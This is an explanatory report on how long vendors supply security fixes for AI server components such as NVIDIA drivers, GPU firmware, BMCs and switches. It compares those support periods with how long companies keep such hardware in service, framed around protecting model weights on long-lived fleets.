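# Vendor support lifetimes and end-of-life components in long-lived AI hardware fleets

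## What does vendor support cover, and which parts of an AI server need it?

Vendor support is a computer equipment maker's promise to fix software faults, answer questions and replace broken parts after the sale. Software fixes matter most for security, because researchers and attackers keep finding new flaws in equipment that has run for years, and usually only the vendor can issue a fix. Vendors set the dates when support ends, while owners decide separately how long to keep a machine in use (its service life). If an owner keeps a machine after the vendor stops promising security fixes, the remaining years of use are a support gap.

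An AI server has no single end-of-support date. Besides the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, it contains network cards and several small auxiliary computers. Each of these parts runs its own code, often from a different supplier.

An intruder would want such a machine's model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Training takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing; RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights skips all of that, but still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). The developer's restrictions and monitoring do not apply to the copy. Weights are also easier to steal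 than research know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes weights as a single digital object, whereas know-how is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. Few thefts have come to light, according to Alper's Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, so the concern rests more on the weights' value than on recorded losses. A weight-bearing cluster is a group of networked machines that store, load or transmit weights in usable form. This includes both training clusters and clusters that only answer users' queries, since a model cannot run unless its weights are in memory.

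An owner might buy one DGX A100, a server that NVIDIA sells as a complete system, in January 2024 and keep it for six years, until January 2030. According to NVIDIA, the server contains eight A100 GPUs, six NVSwitch chips that connect them, two 64-core AMD processors and up to ten network cards. The larger of its two versions has 640 GB of GPU memory and 30 TB of drive storage. RAND estimated in 2024 that a frontier model's weights took up terabytes, so the server's drives could hold a complete copy, but its GPUs could run only a smaller model.

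### The parts and who fixes them

Firmware is software stored on a device, beneath the operating system. NVIDIA collects most of the DGX A100's firmware into one package, which it calls a firmware update container. The parts list in NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 26.2.1*, from early 2026, includes the drives and power supplies but not the network cards.

| Part | Who writes the code | How a fix reaches the DGX A100's owner |
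|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | NVIDIA | Driver release from NVIDIA |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Partly with the driver, partly in the container |
| GPU baseboard | NVIDIA and chip suppliers | Container |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | AMI, a firmware company | AMI to NVIDIA, then container |
| BIOS and processor microcode | AMD, for the processor's share | AMD to NVIDIA, then container |
| Network card firmware | NVIDIA | Separate release page |
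| Switch operating system | NVIDIA, another vendor or an open-source project | Depends on the system the owner runs |

The driver is software on the host (the main computer inside the server) that lets the operating system and applications use the GPU. Part of the driver runs in the kernel, the most privileged layer of the operating system, and controls access to the GPU memory that holds a model's weights while it runs. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in this part of the driver that could give a user improper access to GPU resources. The consequences can include disclosing information and letting the attacker run their own code. Such flaws matter most on servers shared by several people or customers, because the attacker must already have some access.

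Owners do not always know whom to ask for a driver fix. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a team responsible for Dell GPU servers at a financial firm wrote that Dell had referred them to NVIDIA, but they had no support contract with NVIDIA.

GPU firmware comes in two pieces, which reach the owner separately. The video BIOS is on the GPU board and starts the GPU; on the DGX A100, it comes in the container. Some GPUs also have a GPU System Processor, which takes over start-up and management work from the driver. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, NVIDIA distributes this processor's firmware with the driver. The sample output in the Linux counterpart, *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, shows a firmware version number from the driver's series. An owner who stops updating the driver also stops updating this firmware.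 An attacker who controlled either piece would be operating beneath the driver, where security software on the host can detect little.

The GPUs sit together on one large board. On the HGX A100, NVSwitch chips link all eight (NVIDIA, 2020). The DGX A100's GPU tray also has a programmable logic chip and a small controller, both with firmware in the container. Later generations added a fuller management computer to the board, the HGX Management Controller, which gives an intruder another component to attack. NIST's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* records a flaw on eight-GPU boards of the Hopper generation, the A100's successor, that could let an administrator of the server's BMC gain administrator access to the GPU board's controller and then run code or read data. NVIDIA fixed it together with a flaw in the GPU's video BIOS, according to heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture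 conceivable*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the same kind of flaw in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems.

The BMC is probably the worst part to lose vendor support for. It is a small computer on the server's mainboard, used to administer the server remotely. *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Moore, 2026), describes it as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts, which starts before the host and keeps running after the host shuts down. One login gives control of the keyboard, screen, power, start-up disk and firmware updates. On some models, researchers have read and written the host's memory from the BMC without any help from the operating system. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks does not change the BMC's storage. Even a firmware upgrade may not remove malware from the BMC. A malicious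 program discovered in 2021 on Hewlett Packard Enterprise controllers faked the upgrade and remained installed.

NVIDIA's own testers got equally far. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how they found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's BMC firmware, wrote nine working exploits, and moved from the BMC to a command line on the host without a host password. They also showed that the BMC could turn off Secure Boot, which stops a server from starting an operating system that lacks a trusted signature. TechSpot reported that AMI then patched its code and coordinated fixes with its customers, who include Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA. BMC fixes normally take this route, and an owner gets no fix until the maker of their server has built and released its own version. InfoQ (2026) warns that the owner's organisation can also end up with neither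 the infrastructure team nor the security team responsible for the BMC.

The BIOS starts the host and hands control to the operating system. Microcode is a set of instructions inside the processor that the processor's maker can revise after sale. AMD passes fixes for its share of this code to NVIDIA, which builds them into the DGX A100's BIOS. Version 26.2.1 of the container fixed six vulnerabilities reported by AMD and eleven in the BMC reported by AMI. Malicious code in the BIOS runs before any defence on the host starts, and it can control what the host starts and which checks are applied.

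A server loads a model's weights through its network cards. The DGX A100 has ConnectX-6 or ConnectX-7 cards, a line NVIDIA acquired with Mellanox. Their driver comes with the server's operating system, but NVIDIA publishes their firmware on a separate release page, so an owner who installs every container can still be running old firmware on the cards. The cards can read and write the host's memory without going through the processor (RDMA), which gives hostile firmware on a card a path to the memory's contents. Moore points out a second path through the internal management connection that network cards and the GPU board share with the BMC. Any device attached to that connection can use it without a credential.

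Switches carry traffic between servers, so someone who controls a switch can copy or redirect that traffic, including model weights if the cluster does not encrypt them in transit. Who is responsible for fixes depends on the switch's operating system. The support table in NVIDIA's *References and Guidelines* lists full hardware and software support for NVIDIA Ethernet switches that run Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's own system. If the owner runs SONiC, an open-source system, NVIDIA covers only the interfaces between SONiC and the switch hardware. With plain Linux, NVIDIA still supports the hardware but offers only best-effort help with the software, with no guaranteed response.

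### The stages of a product's life

Vendors withdraw a product in steps. Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, publishes its steps in some detail. The right-hand column below gives the standard intervals from its *End-of-Life Policy*, counted from end of sale.

| Stage | What stops | Cisco's standard interval |
|---|---|---|
| End of sale | Orders | Start of the count, usually after six months' notice |
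| Last shipment | Deliveries | 3 months |
| End of software maintenance | Routine bug-fix releases | 1 year |
| End of security support | The promise of fixes for new vulnerabilities | 3 years for operating systems, 2 for applications |
| End of service life | Parts, advice and every service contract | 5 years |

The fourth row takes some interpretation because Cisco's policy promises bug fixes and patches "where available" up to those dates but does not single out security. eol.network's *Cisco Hardware Lifecycle Policy*, a third-party collection, quotes a separate Cisco milestone for the last planned security fix. Webex, Cisco's conferencing business, has different terms and offers five years of fixes for critical and security problems, if possible.

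All these intervals start at the end of sale, regardless of when the customer bought the equipment. A customer who orders on the last day and waits three months for delivery loses three months of support before the equipment arrives. A current support contract is also weak evidence that security fixes are still coming. For about two years, between the last two rows of the table, a customer can hold a valid contract, receive spare parts and talk to an engineer without any promise of fixes for newly found vulnerabilities in the operating system.

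"End of life" is also ambiguous, because NVIDIA and Cisco define it in nearly identical words as the entire process from the first business steps to the point where the product is obsolete. If an inventory marks a switch "end of life", the vendor may have stopped taking orders last month and still plan years of fixes, or it may have released the last fix years ago. NVIDIA's general definitions include two dates within the process, end of sale and end of service life (typically five years later), but no separate date for the end of security fixes, so owners have to look for that date product by product.

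### When a software version expires and when the hardware does

Support also ends for software versions, far more often. NVIDIA generally maintains the latest version of a product and the one before it. It releases GPU drivers in several parallel branches, which its *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* describes. New Feature branches receive no updates after release. Production branches get security fixes for one year and long-term support (LTS) branches for three. In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed a group of driver flaws that affected Linux branches R595, R580 and R535, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions.

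After branch expiry, an owner can keep the same GPU and receive fixes again by moving to a newer branch. The move requires testing and downtime, and it may force other changes.

Hardware expiry begins when no newer branch supports the device. R580 is the last branch for NVIDIA's Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs, all older than the A100. Their owners can stay on R580 until NVIDIA stops maintaining it in 2028, but will then have no newer branch to upgrade to. When a branch stops receiving updates, moving to a newer one takes an afternoon if the GPU is supported there; otherwise, the owner permanently loses access to fixes. Paying for software does not extend hardware support. For example, Cisco may still sell networking subscriptions that run past a device's last day of support, but under its policy the device's support still ends on that day.

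The two kinds of expiry can also interact. NVIDIA supports version 26.2.1 of the DGX A100 firmware container only with particular releases of the server's operating system, so an owner running an older release may have to upgrade it before installing the firmware. The firmware update takes about 46 minutes, and all GPU work has to stop while it runs. An owner who puts off these updates can fall years behind while NVIDIA still fully supports the machine.

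### Signed firmware

When a vendor stops issuing firmware fixes, even a capable owner usually can't install their own, because the device accepts only code that the vendor has signed. The vendor computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware file and signs it with a secret key. The device holds the matching public key and uses it to check the signature against the file before installing or starting the new code. If even one bit of the file has changed, the check fails. This prevents intruders from installing altered firmware.

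The driver is a partial exception, because it runs on the host, where the administrator decides what to load. NVIDIA offers the kernel part of its driver both as a proprietary version and as what it calls the open kernel modules, whose source code a skilled owner could change. But the firmware for the GPU's internal processor still comes as a compiled binary. Even the independent open-source driver for NVIDIA cards relies on binaries extracted from NVIDIA's package, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

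The owner of the DGX A100 depends on NVIDIA for nearly every layer below the operating system until January 2030, apart from ways around the signature check that researchers have found on some devices. AMI may know how to fix a BMC flaw, and AMD a processor flaw, but NVIDIA still has to release the fix before this server can use it.

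## How long do AI accelerators stay in service?

The owner of a DGX A100 needs NVIDIA's fixes only while the server is running, so support dates are of little use without an estimate of how long such machines run. Many of the published figures come from company accounts. A company that buys a server spreads the price over the years it expects to use the machine (the accounting life) and records each year's share as an expense called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, for which depreciation is $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Choosing the longer life for the same chip raises reported profit.

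### Accounting lives in company filings

Most large owners of AI accelerators (GPUs and other chips built for AI work) spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. Alphabet's figure below is a round number from Tully (2026), *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*. The others come from the companies' own filings and statements.

| Company | Accounting life of servers and network equipment | Last change |
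|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Down from 6 to 5 for some equipment, January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most equipment | Up from 5, January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Up from 4 to 6, July 2022 |
| Oracle | 6 years | Up from 5, June 2024 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Up from 5, January 2023 |
| Alphabet | Roughly 5 or 6 years | Tully gives no date |

Amazon lengthened the accounting life of its servers from five years to six in January 2024, then returned some of them to five years in January 2025. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attributes the cut to faster technological development, particularly in AI. The cut added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation that year. Meta (2025) made the opposite change in the same month and expected it to reduce depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Microsoft and CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, had cited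 advances in technology as a reason for lengthening their servers' lives, which is much the same reason Amazon gave for shortening them.

Microsoft gives a useful-life range of two to six years in its accounts for the year to June 2026, unchanged since fiscal 2024, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. From fiscal 2027 it will spread the cost of datacentres and offices over 25 years instead of 15, BTW Media reported, but that change covers only the buildings.

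Small changes in these estimates are worth a lot of money. Meta's half-year extension added $2.6 billion to its 2025 profit of $60.5 billion, or about 4%, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. This gives managers a reason to prefer longer estimates, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

### Why accounting life is weak evidence

An accounting life is a forecast of how long a company will use its equipment. A server can keep running for years after its value in the accounts reaches zero. A company can also retire equipment before the forecast date, as Amazon did with some servers and network equipment in late 2024.

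The forecasts also cover many kinds of equipment. Microsoft's estimate of two to six years applies to every server and switch it owns, including those not used for AI. Leases complicate the figure further, because Microsoft depreciates equipment over its useful life or the lease term, whichever is shorter. A server leased for four years would have an accounting life of at most four years, even if its owner then leased it to someone else.

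Write-downs may not reveal that a company has assumed much too long a service life for its equipment. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* records no material write-downs of long-lived assets from 2023 to 2025, but the test for them is lenient. Rajgopal explains that under US rules, a company writes equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling the equipment is less than its value in the accounts. The company doesn't discount future cash for the delay in receiving it, and it usually tests groups of assets together. Suppose a server is valued at $100,000 in the accounts and its owner expects it to bring in $35,000 a year for three more years. The total is $105,000, so the owner doesn't write the server down, although a buyer who wanted any reasonable return would pay less than $100,000 for it today.

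### The dispute over two, three or six years

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits this way. According to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*, he said that NVIDIA's chips have a product cycle of two to three years, while their owners spread the cost over five or six. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. NVIDIA says that customers use its chips for four to six years. In a shareholder letter that Tully cites, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave five to six years for the cloud division's chips, servers and network gear. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that better software keeps even old hardware productive for longer, Rajgopal reports.

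The DGX A100 bought in January 2024 would reach the end of its useful life between January 2026 and January 2027 under Burry's figure of two to three years. Under NVIDIA's figure of four to six years, it would do so between January 2028 and January 2030.

A product cycle measures how often a better chip comes out, so Burry needs a further argument that owners should treat the old chip as worn out by then. Chris Brightman, chief executive of the investment firm Research Affiliates, provides one by counting hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital (roughly, the return investors require on the money tied up in it). Tully reports that, by Brightman's figures, the H100 (the A100's successor) makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman concludes that AI hardware loses its economic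 value in about three years, although it can physically run for much longer.

But a loss on this definition doesn't by itself give the owner a reason to switch the H100 off, because the owner has already bought it and can't get the depreciation back by stopping. If depreciation made up $6,000 of the fourth year's costs, for example, an H100 that lost $4,400 would still bring in at least $1,600 more than it cost to run. The owner would do better to keep it on unless a buyer offered more than its future earnings were worth. The GPU may therefore stay in service for years after the supposed end of its economic life, even if the investment was a poor one and Burry is right about the accounts.

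Electricity is a better reason to retire a GPU early. Each new generation does more computing per watt, and Brightman points out that the largest cloud companies cannot easily get more power. At a site that already uses all the electricity it can get, an old GPU may still cover its running costs, but a new one would do more computing with the same power. He estimates that only about a third of these companies' hardware spending goes on expansion and the rest is needed to maintain existing capacity, which would mean a lot of replacement. However, Rajgopal notes that new chips may need different buildings, power supplies and cooling, so they cannot always go where the old ones were. A company with old halls and spare electricity has much less reason to replace working machines than one whose power is fully committed.

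Two kinds of evidence would settle most of this dispute. Burry's accounting claim depends on how much GPUs earn in their fourth, fifth and sixth years compared with the depreciation still charged on them. Rental prices are relevant because customers who pay well for an old GPU find it useful. However, a shortage can raise rents for a while, and the market for used AI chips is thin enough that one month's prices can mislead in either direction. For service life, the most useful evidence would be the dates when operators switched off each generation and their reasons for doing so. Only service life matters for security support, because a GPU needs security fixes for as long as it runs, even if it earns a poor return.

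### What rental contracts add

Long rental contracts are somewhat better evidence than accounting lives, because customers have committed money to them. CoreWeave's initial contracts generally run for one to six years, and customers usually have to pay whether or not they use the machines. Such commitments brought in 98% of its revenue in 2025. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, has said that contracts usually last four to five years for both businesses and the largest cloud customers, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*.

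At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had $60.7 billion of contracted work still to deliver. It expected to deliver 19% of that, or about $11.5 billion, from 2030 through 2032. Some of these contracts had not yet started, so the figure doesn't show that anyone will be renting a seven-year-old GPU. Customers also generally buy capacity rather than particular machines, which may leave CoreWeave free to replace the hardware during a contract. CoreWeave has told investors that it replaces older components with newer technology, according to an extract in *Primary documents*, an online collection. Even so, a provider that signs a five-year contract at today's prices has good reason to keep the same machines running if they still do the job.

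Similar contracts also keep older chips in use at AI developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long-term contracts, so its chips stay in the fleet for several years while new ones are added. This matters for clusters that hold model weights, because a developer with the newest models can still be running much older hardware.

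### From frontier training to inference and resale

Burry's short estimate of a GPU's service life and NVIDIA's long one can both be true of the same GPU, because owners can move it to less demanding work as it ages. Training a frontier model uses thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so the job runs at roughly the speed of the slowest one. Owners therefore want the newest GPUs for this work, all of one generation, and a faster chip can replace an older one there within two or three years.

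The owner can then use the old GPU for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Inference servers can work on separate requests, so a slow one adds capacity without holding back the rest. Each server mainly needs enough memory for the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 GB. The larger DGX A100 has 640 GB of GPU memory, so it could hold three copies, with 220 GB left for the requests themselves. If the owner's main models become too large for the server, it can still run smaller ones, adapt existing models with a little extra training, or test new software.

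A GPU bought on release might spend its first two or three years in frontier training and the next three or four on inference and smaller jobs. The DGX A100 in the example was probably never used for frontier training, because by January 2024 the A100 had been out for more than three years and the H100 was already on sale. Its owner most likely bought it for inference or modest training runs, so the argument that newer chips push old ones out of frontier work is little help in predicting when this server will retire.

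Most of these moves leave model weights on the machine, and a GPU in its fifth year may hold a more valuable model than the one it helped train when new.

Resale can extend service life further, but the market is thin, and specialised equipment can be worth far more to its present owner than to any buyer. Meta never sells its chips, according to Rajgopal, and has internal uses for them, such as ranking advertisements. Buyers of used equipment get only the remaining vendor support. A server that its first owner records as retired after four years may run for another three somewhere else.

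An owner can keep a server in service after a GPU or power supply fails by replacing the failed part, as long as spares are available. Once the vendor stops supplying parts, replacing one broken component may cost more than the server is worth.

### Switches and storage servers

Switches and storage servers may outlast GPUs, since the pressure to buy faster chips doesn't apply to them directly, but the companies' accounts don't show whether they do. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle each give a single useful life or range for servers and network equipment together, and when Amazon cut its figure to five years because of AI, it included some of its network equipment. CoreWeave depreciates its technology equipment over six years, and allows up to 12 for a separate class of datacentre equipment and leasehold improvements.

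Whether a switch stays in service probably depends on how the owner replaces the GPUs. An owner who swaps a few servers at a time can keep the switches if the switches can carry the new servers' traffic. When replacing a whole training cluster, the owner will often buy a faster network too, then retire the old switches with the GPUs or move both to inference. Storage servers depend less on the GPU generation, because their main job is to hold data and deliver it fast enough. Without separate retirement records, six years is a reasonable working figure for all three, though some switches and storage servers may well run longer.

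## How long are GPUs and their drivers supported?

If the owner of the DGX A100 keeps it until January 2030, the GPUs will probably not be the first parts to lose security fixes. NVIDIA plans to stop fixing drivers for the A100's predecessor, the V100, in 2028, about eleven years after its launch, and the A100 launched three years later than the V100. NVIDIA has not said which driver branch will be the last to support the A100, so the A100 has no such date yet.

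### Branches and their end dates

NVIDIA releases a New Feature branch about every quarter and a production branch about every six months, according to its *Driver Lifecycle*. Some production branches become LTS branches, which get three years of fixes instead of one. The table's end dates for the first three branches come from NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*. The release dates and the R620 end date come from endoflife.date, an independent website that tracks software support periods.

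| Branch | Type | Released (Linux) | Fixes end |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | LTS | June 2023 | June 2026 |
| R580 | LTS | August 2025 | June 2028 |
| R595 | Production | March 2026 | March 2027 |
| R620 | Production, probably LTS | November 2026 | November 2029, if LTS |

The last row is less certain than the others because only endoflife.date calls R620 an LTS branch, and that site's end date for R580 is two months later than NVIDIA's own. In late November 2026, NVIDIA Developer Forums listed an R620 driver as the current production release, but this doesn't show whether R620 is LTS, since every LTS branch is also a production branch. NVIDIA may still label it LTS later. For AI Enterprise, NVIDIA's paid software package for its GPUs, NVIDIA's *Infrastructure Layer Software* allows up to six months after general availability to name a release as LTS.

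NVIDIA also promises less for an LTS branch than "three years of support" suggests. It offers critical security updates "on a reasonable effort basis", and its comparison of the branches lists quarterly releases for only one year. In practice, NVIDIA has exceeded this commitment. Three earlier LTS branches, R450, R470 and R535, each received a Linux release in the last seven weeks of their support, based on endoflife.date's dates. NVIDIA also updated R580 in October 2026, after that branch's first year, one day before it updated the newer R595.

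Owners on the LTS track also need the next LTS branch to arrive before their current one expires. NVIDIA says it releases one about every 18 months, but its formal policy commits it to only one per hardware architecture. Since 2019, the gaps between LTS releases have ranged from 13 to 26 months, so owners have always had some time to test the new branch before the old one expired, though only about ten months separate R580's release from R535's expiry.

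### Branch changes in six years

The number of branch changes depends mostly on which track the owner chooses.

NVIDIA never updates old branches on the New Feature track, so the only way to get a fix is to install the next branch. A new branch comes out every quarter, so staying current for six years takes more than 20 branch changes. These branches are for people who want to try new features, and a server that holds model weights has little reason to run them.

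Staying on the production track has meant changing drivers more than once a year, because each new branch was already three to five months old when the previous one reached the end of its one-year term. Suppose the DGX A100's owner started on R535 in January 2024 and moved to the newest production branch each time the current one's term ended. The owner would have had to install R550 by June 2024, R570 by April 2025, R580 by January 2026 and R595 by August 2026, with R620 due by March 2027. That is five changes in a little over three years. At this rate, the owner would make about nine changes by January 2030, compared with five to six over the server's life at one change a year.

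With LTS branches, the owner needs two or three branch changes. R535 is supported until June 2026 and R580 until June 2028. If the owner then moves to R620, and R620 is an LTS branch, its fixes end in November 2029, so the owner would need a third change to cover the last two months before the server retires. Moving from R580 to a later LTS branch could avoid the third change, but if that branch comes 18 months after R620, it will arrive in May 2028, only weeks before R580 expires. An owner who wants time for testing should plan for three changes.

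Changing branches can also force other upgrades, as can some updates within a branch. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2026), R580's June 2026 update works only with version 4.3 or later of NVIDIA's GPU monitoring tool. The DGX A100's owner also has to run the program that manages its NVSwitch chips. Nine branch changes therefore take much more work than three, and an owner on the production track has more chances to fall behind.

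### The V100 from 2017 to 2028

The V100 is the newest of NVIDIA's main data-centre training GPUs to have a final driver date. NVIDIA launched it in 2017 and shipped the last units between June 2020 and January 2022, depending on the model, according to its list of GPUs for vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines.

The V100 began losing support in August 2025, when NVIDIA released version 13 of CUDA, the toolkit developers use to write and compile programs for its GPUs. The CUDA 13 compiler cannot build programs for the V100. NVIDIA released R580, the last driver branch for the V100's Volta architecture, at the same time, and advised developers who still needed Volta to stay on R580 and CUDA 12.9.

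Volta next lost support in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of standard neural-network operations. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists Volta as supported in version 9.7.1, but a later version dropped it. This affected PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running models, because its downloads include cuDNN. In release 2.8, PyTorch's developers had restored Volta support to the CUDA 12.8 build while removing two older architectures, according to PyTorch's *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update*. They removed Volta from that build again for release 2.11 because keeping it prevented them from updating cuDNN, according to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*.

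A V100 owner can still install PyTorch 2.11, but only the build based on the older CUDA 12.6. No 2.11 build supports both Volta GPUs, such as the V100, and NVIDIA's recent Blackwell GPUs, so an organisation with both kinds has to maintain two builds of PyTorch.

In May 2026, NVIDIA dropped V100 support from the newest line of AI Enterprise for customers who use the software to share GPUs between virtual machines. NVIDIA's *End of Life Notices* shows that the change applied retroactively to version 8.0, which came out in November 2025 with V100 support. A customer who installed 8.0 at release lost support about six months later. The older 7.x LTS line still supports the V100.

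Driver fixes for the V100 end in June 2028, when R580 expires. A V100 bought at launch will have had about eleven years of fixes, and one of the last units, delivered in January 2022, will have had nearly six and a half. Both buyers could therefore use the GPU for six years with a supported driver, but the later buyer could compile for it with the current CUDA toolkit for only three years and seven months.

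### Why fixes can outlast current software

A compiler builds a GPU program for particular GPU architectures, and a V100 cannot run a program built only for newer ones. CUDA 13 and the newer PyTorch builds no longer include code for the V100, so programs made with them do not run on it.

The driver loads compiled programs, manages the GPU's memory and keeps one user's work apart from another's. R580 still runs V100 programs compiled with CUDA 12.9 or earlier. If a researcher finds a flaw in how the driver checks memory access, NVIDIA can fix it in R580 without changing the compiler or the libraries. Fixing it for an old GPU probably takes little extra work, since NVIDIA uses one driver for many generations and has to fix the same code for newer GPUs anyway.

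NVIDIA treats its consumer graphics cards similarly. It has stopped making regular game improvements for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards but released a driver that addresses security vulnerabilities in them, according to Neowin's *NVIDIA releases new graphics driver for old Pascal and Maxwell graphics cards*.

A V100 can have a security problem before 2028 even if its driver is up to date, because driver patches do not fix flaws in the software that runs on top of the driver. If NVIDIA fixes a cuDNN flaw only in a version without Volta support, V100 owners cannot use the fix. They have to disable the affected function, keep untrusted users away from it, or move the work to another GPU.

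After a GPU's last driver branch expires, the operating system also becomes harder to update. The driver's kernel module must match the Linux kernel's internal interfaces, which change over time. R390, an old LTS branch, received its last Linux release in November 2022, and a user on the NVIDIA Developer Forums has asked for it to support kernels from version 6.8 onwards. An owner may have to keep an old kernel to keep the GPU working. If the Linux distributor no longer maintains that kernel, the owner gets no security fixes for either the kernel or the driver.

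### The A100 and H100

The A100 came out in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. NVIDIA still supports both GPUs on R580 and on the AI Enterprise line that dropped the V100.

| GPU | Launch | Driver fixes confirmed until | Is this the final date? | Newest AI Enterprise line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | June 2028 | Yes | Removed in May 2026 |
| A100 | 2020 | June 2028 | Not announced | Supported |
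| H100 | 2022 | June 2028 | Not announced | Supported |

June 2028 is 19 months before the DGX A100's planned retirement. The A100 would lose fixes then only if no later branch supported it, which is unlikely. A user on the NVIDIA Developer Forums reports a display fault with R620 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card that shares the A100's Ampere architecture, so R620 still supports at least some Ampere cards. If R620 also supports the A100 and is an LTS branch, the gap between the last fixes and retirement shrinks to two months, and any later branch that supports the A100 would close it.

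The closest thing to a rule for when ordinary driver support ends is an informal reply in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *A100 80G End of Life*, written when H100 shipments were just increasing. In it, an NVIDIA representative says that software support typically lasts at least three years after last time buy (end of sale), and usually much longer because of the shared driver. The same reply refers customers to their system vendor for end-of-life statements.

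A three-year support commitment would not guarantee much even as a formal policy. One Stop Systems' *NVIDIA HGX A100 4-GPU 80GB, NVIDIA PCIe A100 80GB CoWoS HBM2*, a notice from a server maker, gives 26 April 2024 as the last order date for two versions of the A100 and 31 December 2024 as the last shipment date. It does not cover the eight-GPU board. If the same dates applied to that board, three years from the last order date would end in April 2027, earlier than the end-of-support date NVIDIA has already published for R580. The "much longer" part fits the V100, whose driver support will continue for more than six years after the last unit shipped.

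NVIDIA has a firmer written rule for vGPU software. Customers with a subscription get support for at least six years after the last GPU of a model ships, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware & Software Support and Lifecycle*. But the GPU-by-GPU dates that NVIDIA published in April 2026 fall short of this for three models:

| GPU | Last shipped | Support ends | Short of six years by |
|---|---|---|---|
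| Tesla P6 | August 2021 | July 2026 | 13 months |
| Tesla P40 | April 2021 | July 2026 | 9 months |
| Tesla M10 | November 2022 | July 2028 | 4 months |

All three dates coincide with the end of a software branch that also serves other GPUs. NVIDIA seems to retire GPUs in groups when a convenient branch ends, so a model that sold for longer than the rest of its group gets a shorter period of support after sales end.

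That list omits the A100 but includes the A40, another Ampere data-centre GPU, which last shipped in December 2024. Under the six-year rule, the A40 would have support until December 2030. An A100 on the same schedule would still have eleven months of support left when the DGX A100 retires. If its support fell as far short of six years as the P6's, it would end in November 2029.

The V100's history suggests a somewhat later date. If NVIDIA again stops driver fixes eleven years after launch, the A100 will lose them in about 2031 and the H100 in about 2033. If it again removes GPUs from the CUDA compiler after eight years, it will drop the A100 in about 2028 and the H100 in about 2030. These are rough estimates from one GPU, and NVIDIA dropped Volta together with two older architectures, so age alone did not determine the date. They still suggest that the DGX A100 could spend its last two years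 with a patched driver but increasingly outdated software. The owner may therefore retire the server early or keep it running an older AI model that doesn't need newer software.

The published dates cover less of the planned life of an H100 bought today. An owner who buys one at the end of 2026 and keeps it for six years needs fixes until the end of 2032. R580 covers the first year and a half, and R620 might cover almost three years. Fixes after that depend on driver branches that NVIDIA has not yet released.

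### AMD's Instinct GPUs

At least one of AMD's Instinct GPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's data-centre models, had a shorter support period. AMD launched the Instinct MI50 in November 2018. In 2023 it stopped adding features for the MI50 to ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, and said that bug fixes and critical security patches would end in the second quarter of 2024. That was about five and a half years after launch, so even an MI50 bought on launch day would have gone without fixes for the last few months of a six-year service life.

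One generation is weak evidence of AMD's overall policy, and the MI50's case is not quite comparable with the end of R580. The kernel part of AMD's driver is open source and part of Linux, so Linux developers can keep fixing it after ROCm drops a GPU. The MI50's loss of support was closer to the V100's with CUDA 13, although AMD also ended security patches for its own libraries. Anyone planning to keep Instinct GPUs for six years should check support for ROCm and the kernel driver separately.

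### Hardware help and GPU firmware

NVIDIA stops helping with faulty GPUs sooner than it stops providing drivers for them. Its comprehensive support package from June 2025 includes hardware troubleshooting for the H100 and newer models (NVIDIA, 2025), but only as SXM modules, which sit together on a large board, or in the newer GB200 and GB300 systems. It excludes PCIe cards, which plug into an ordinary server slot. NVIDIA's *GPU Expert Support Covered Products* (2025) has the same list. Neither document includes the A100, which was only five years old at the time.

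This does not affect driver fixes. Both packages also cover GPU software without limiting it to particular models. But the owner of a DGX A100 has to get help with a broken GPU through the whole server's support contract, and NVIDIA generally ends service about five years after a product's end of sale.

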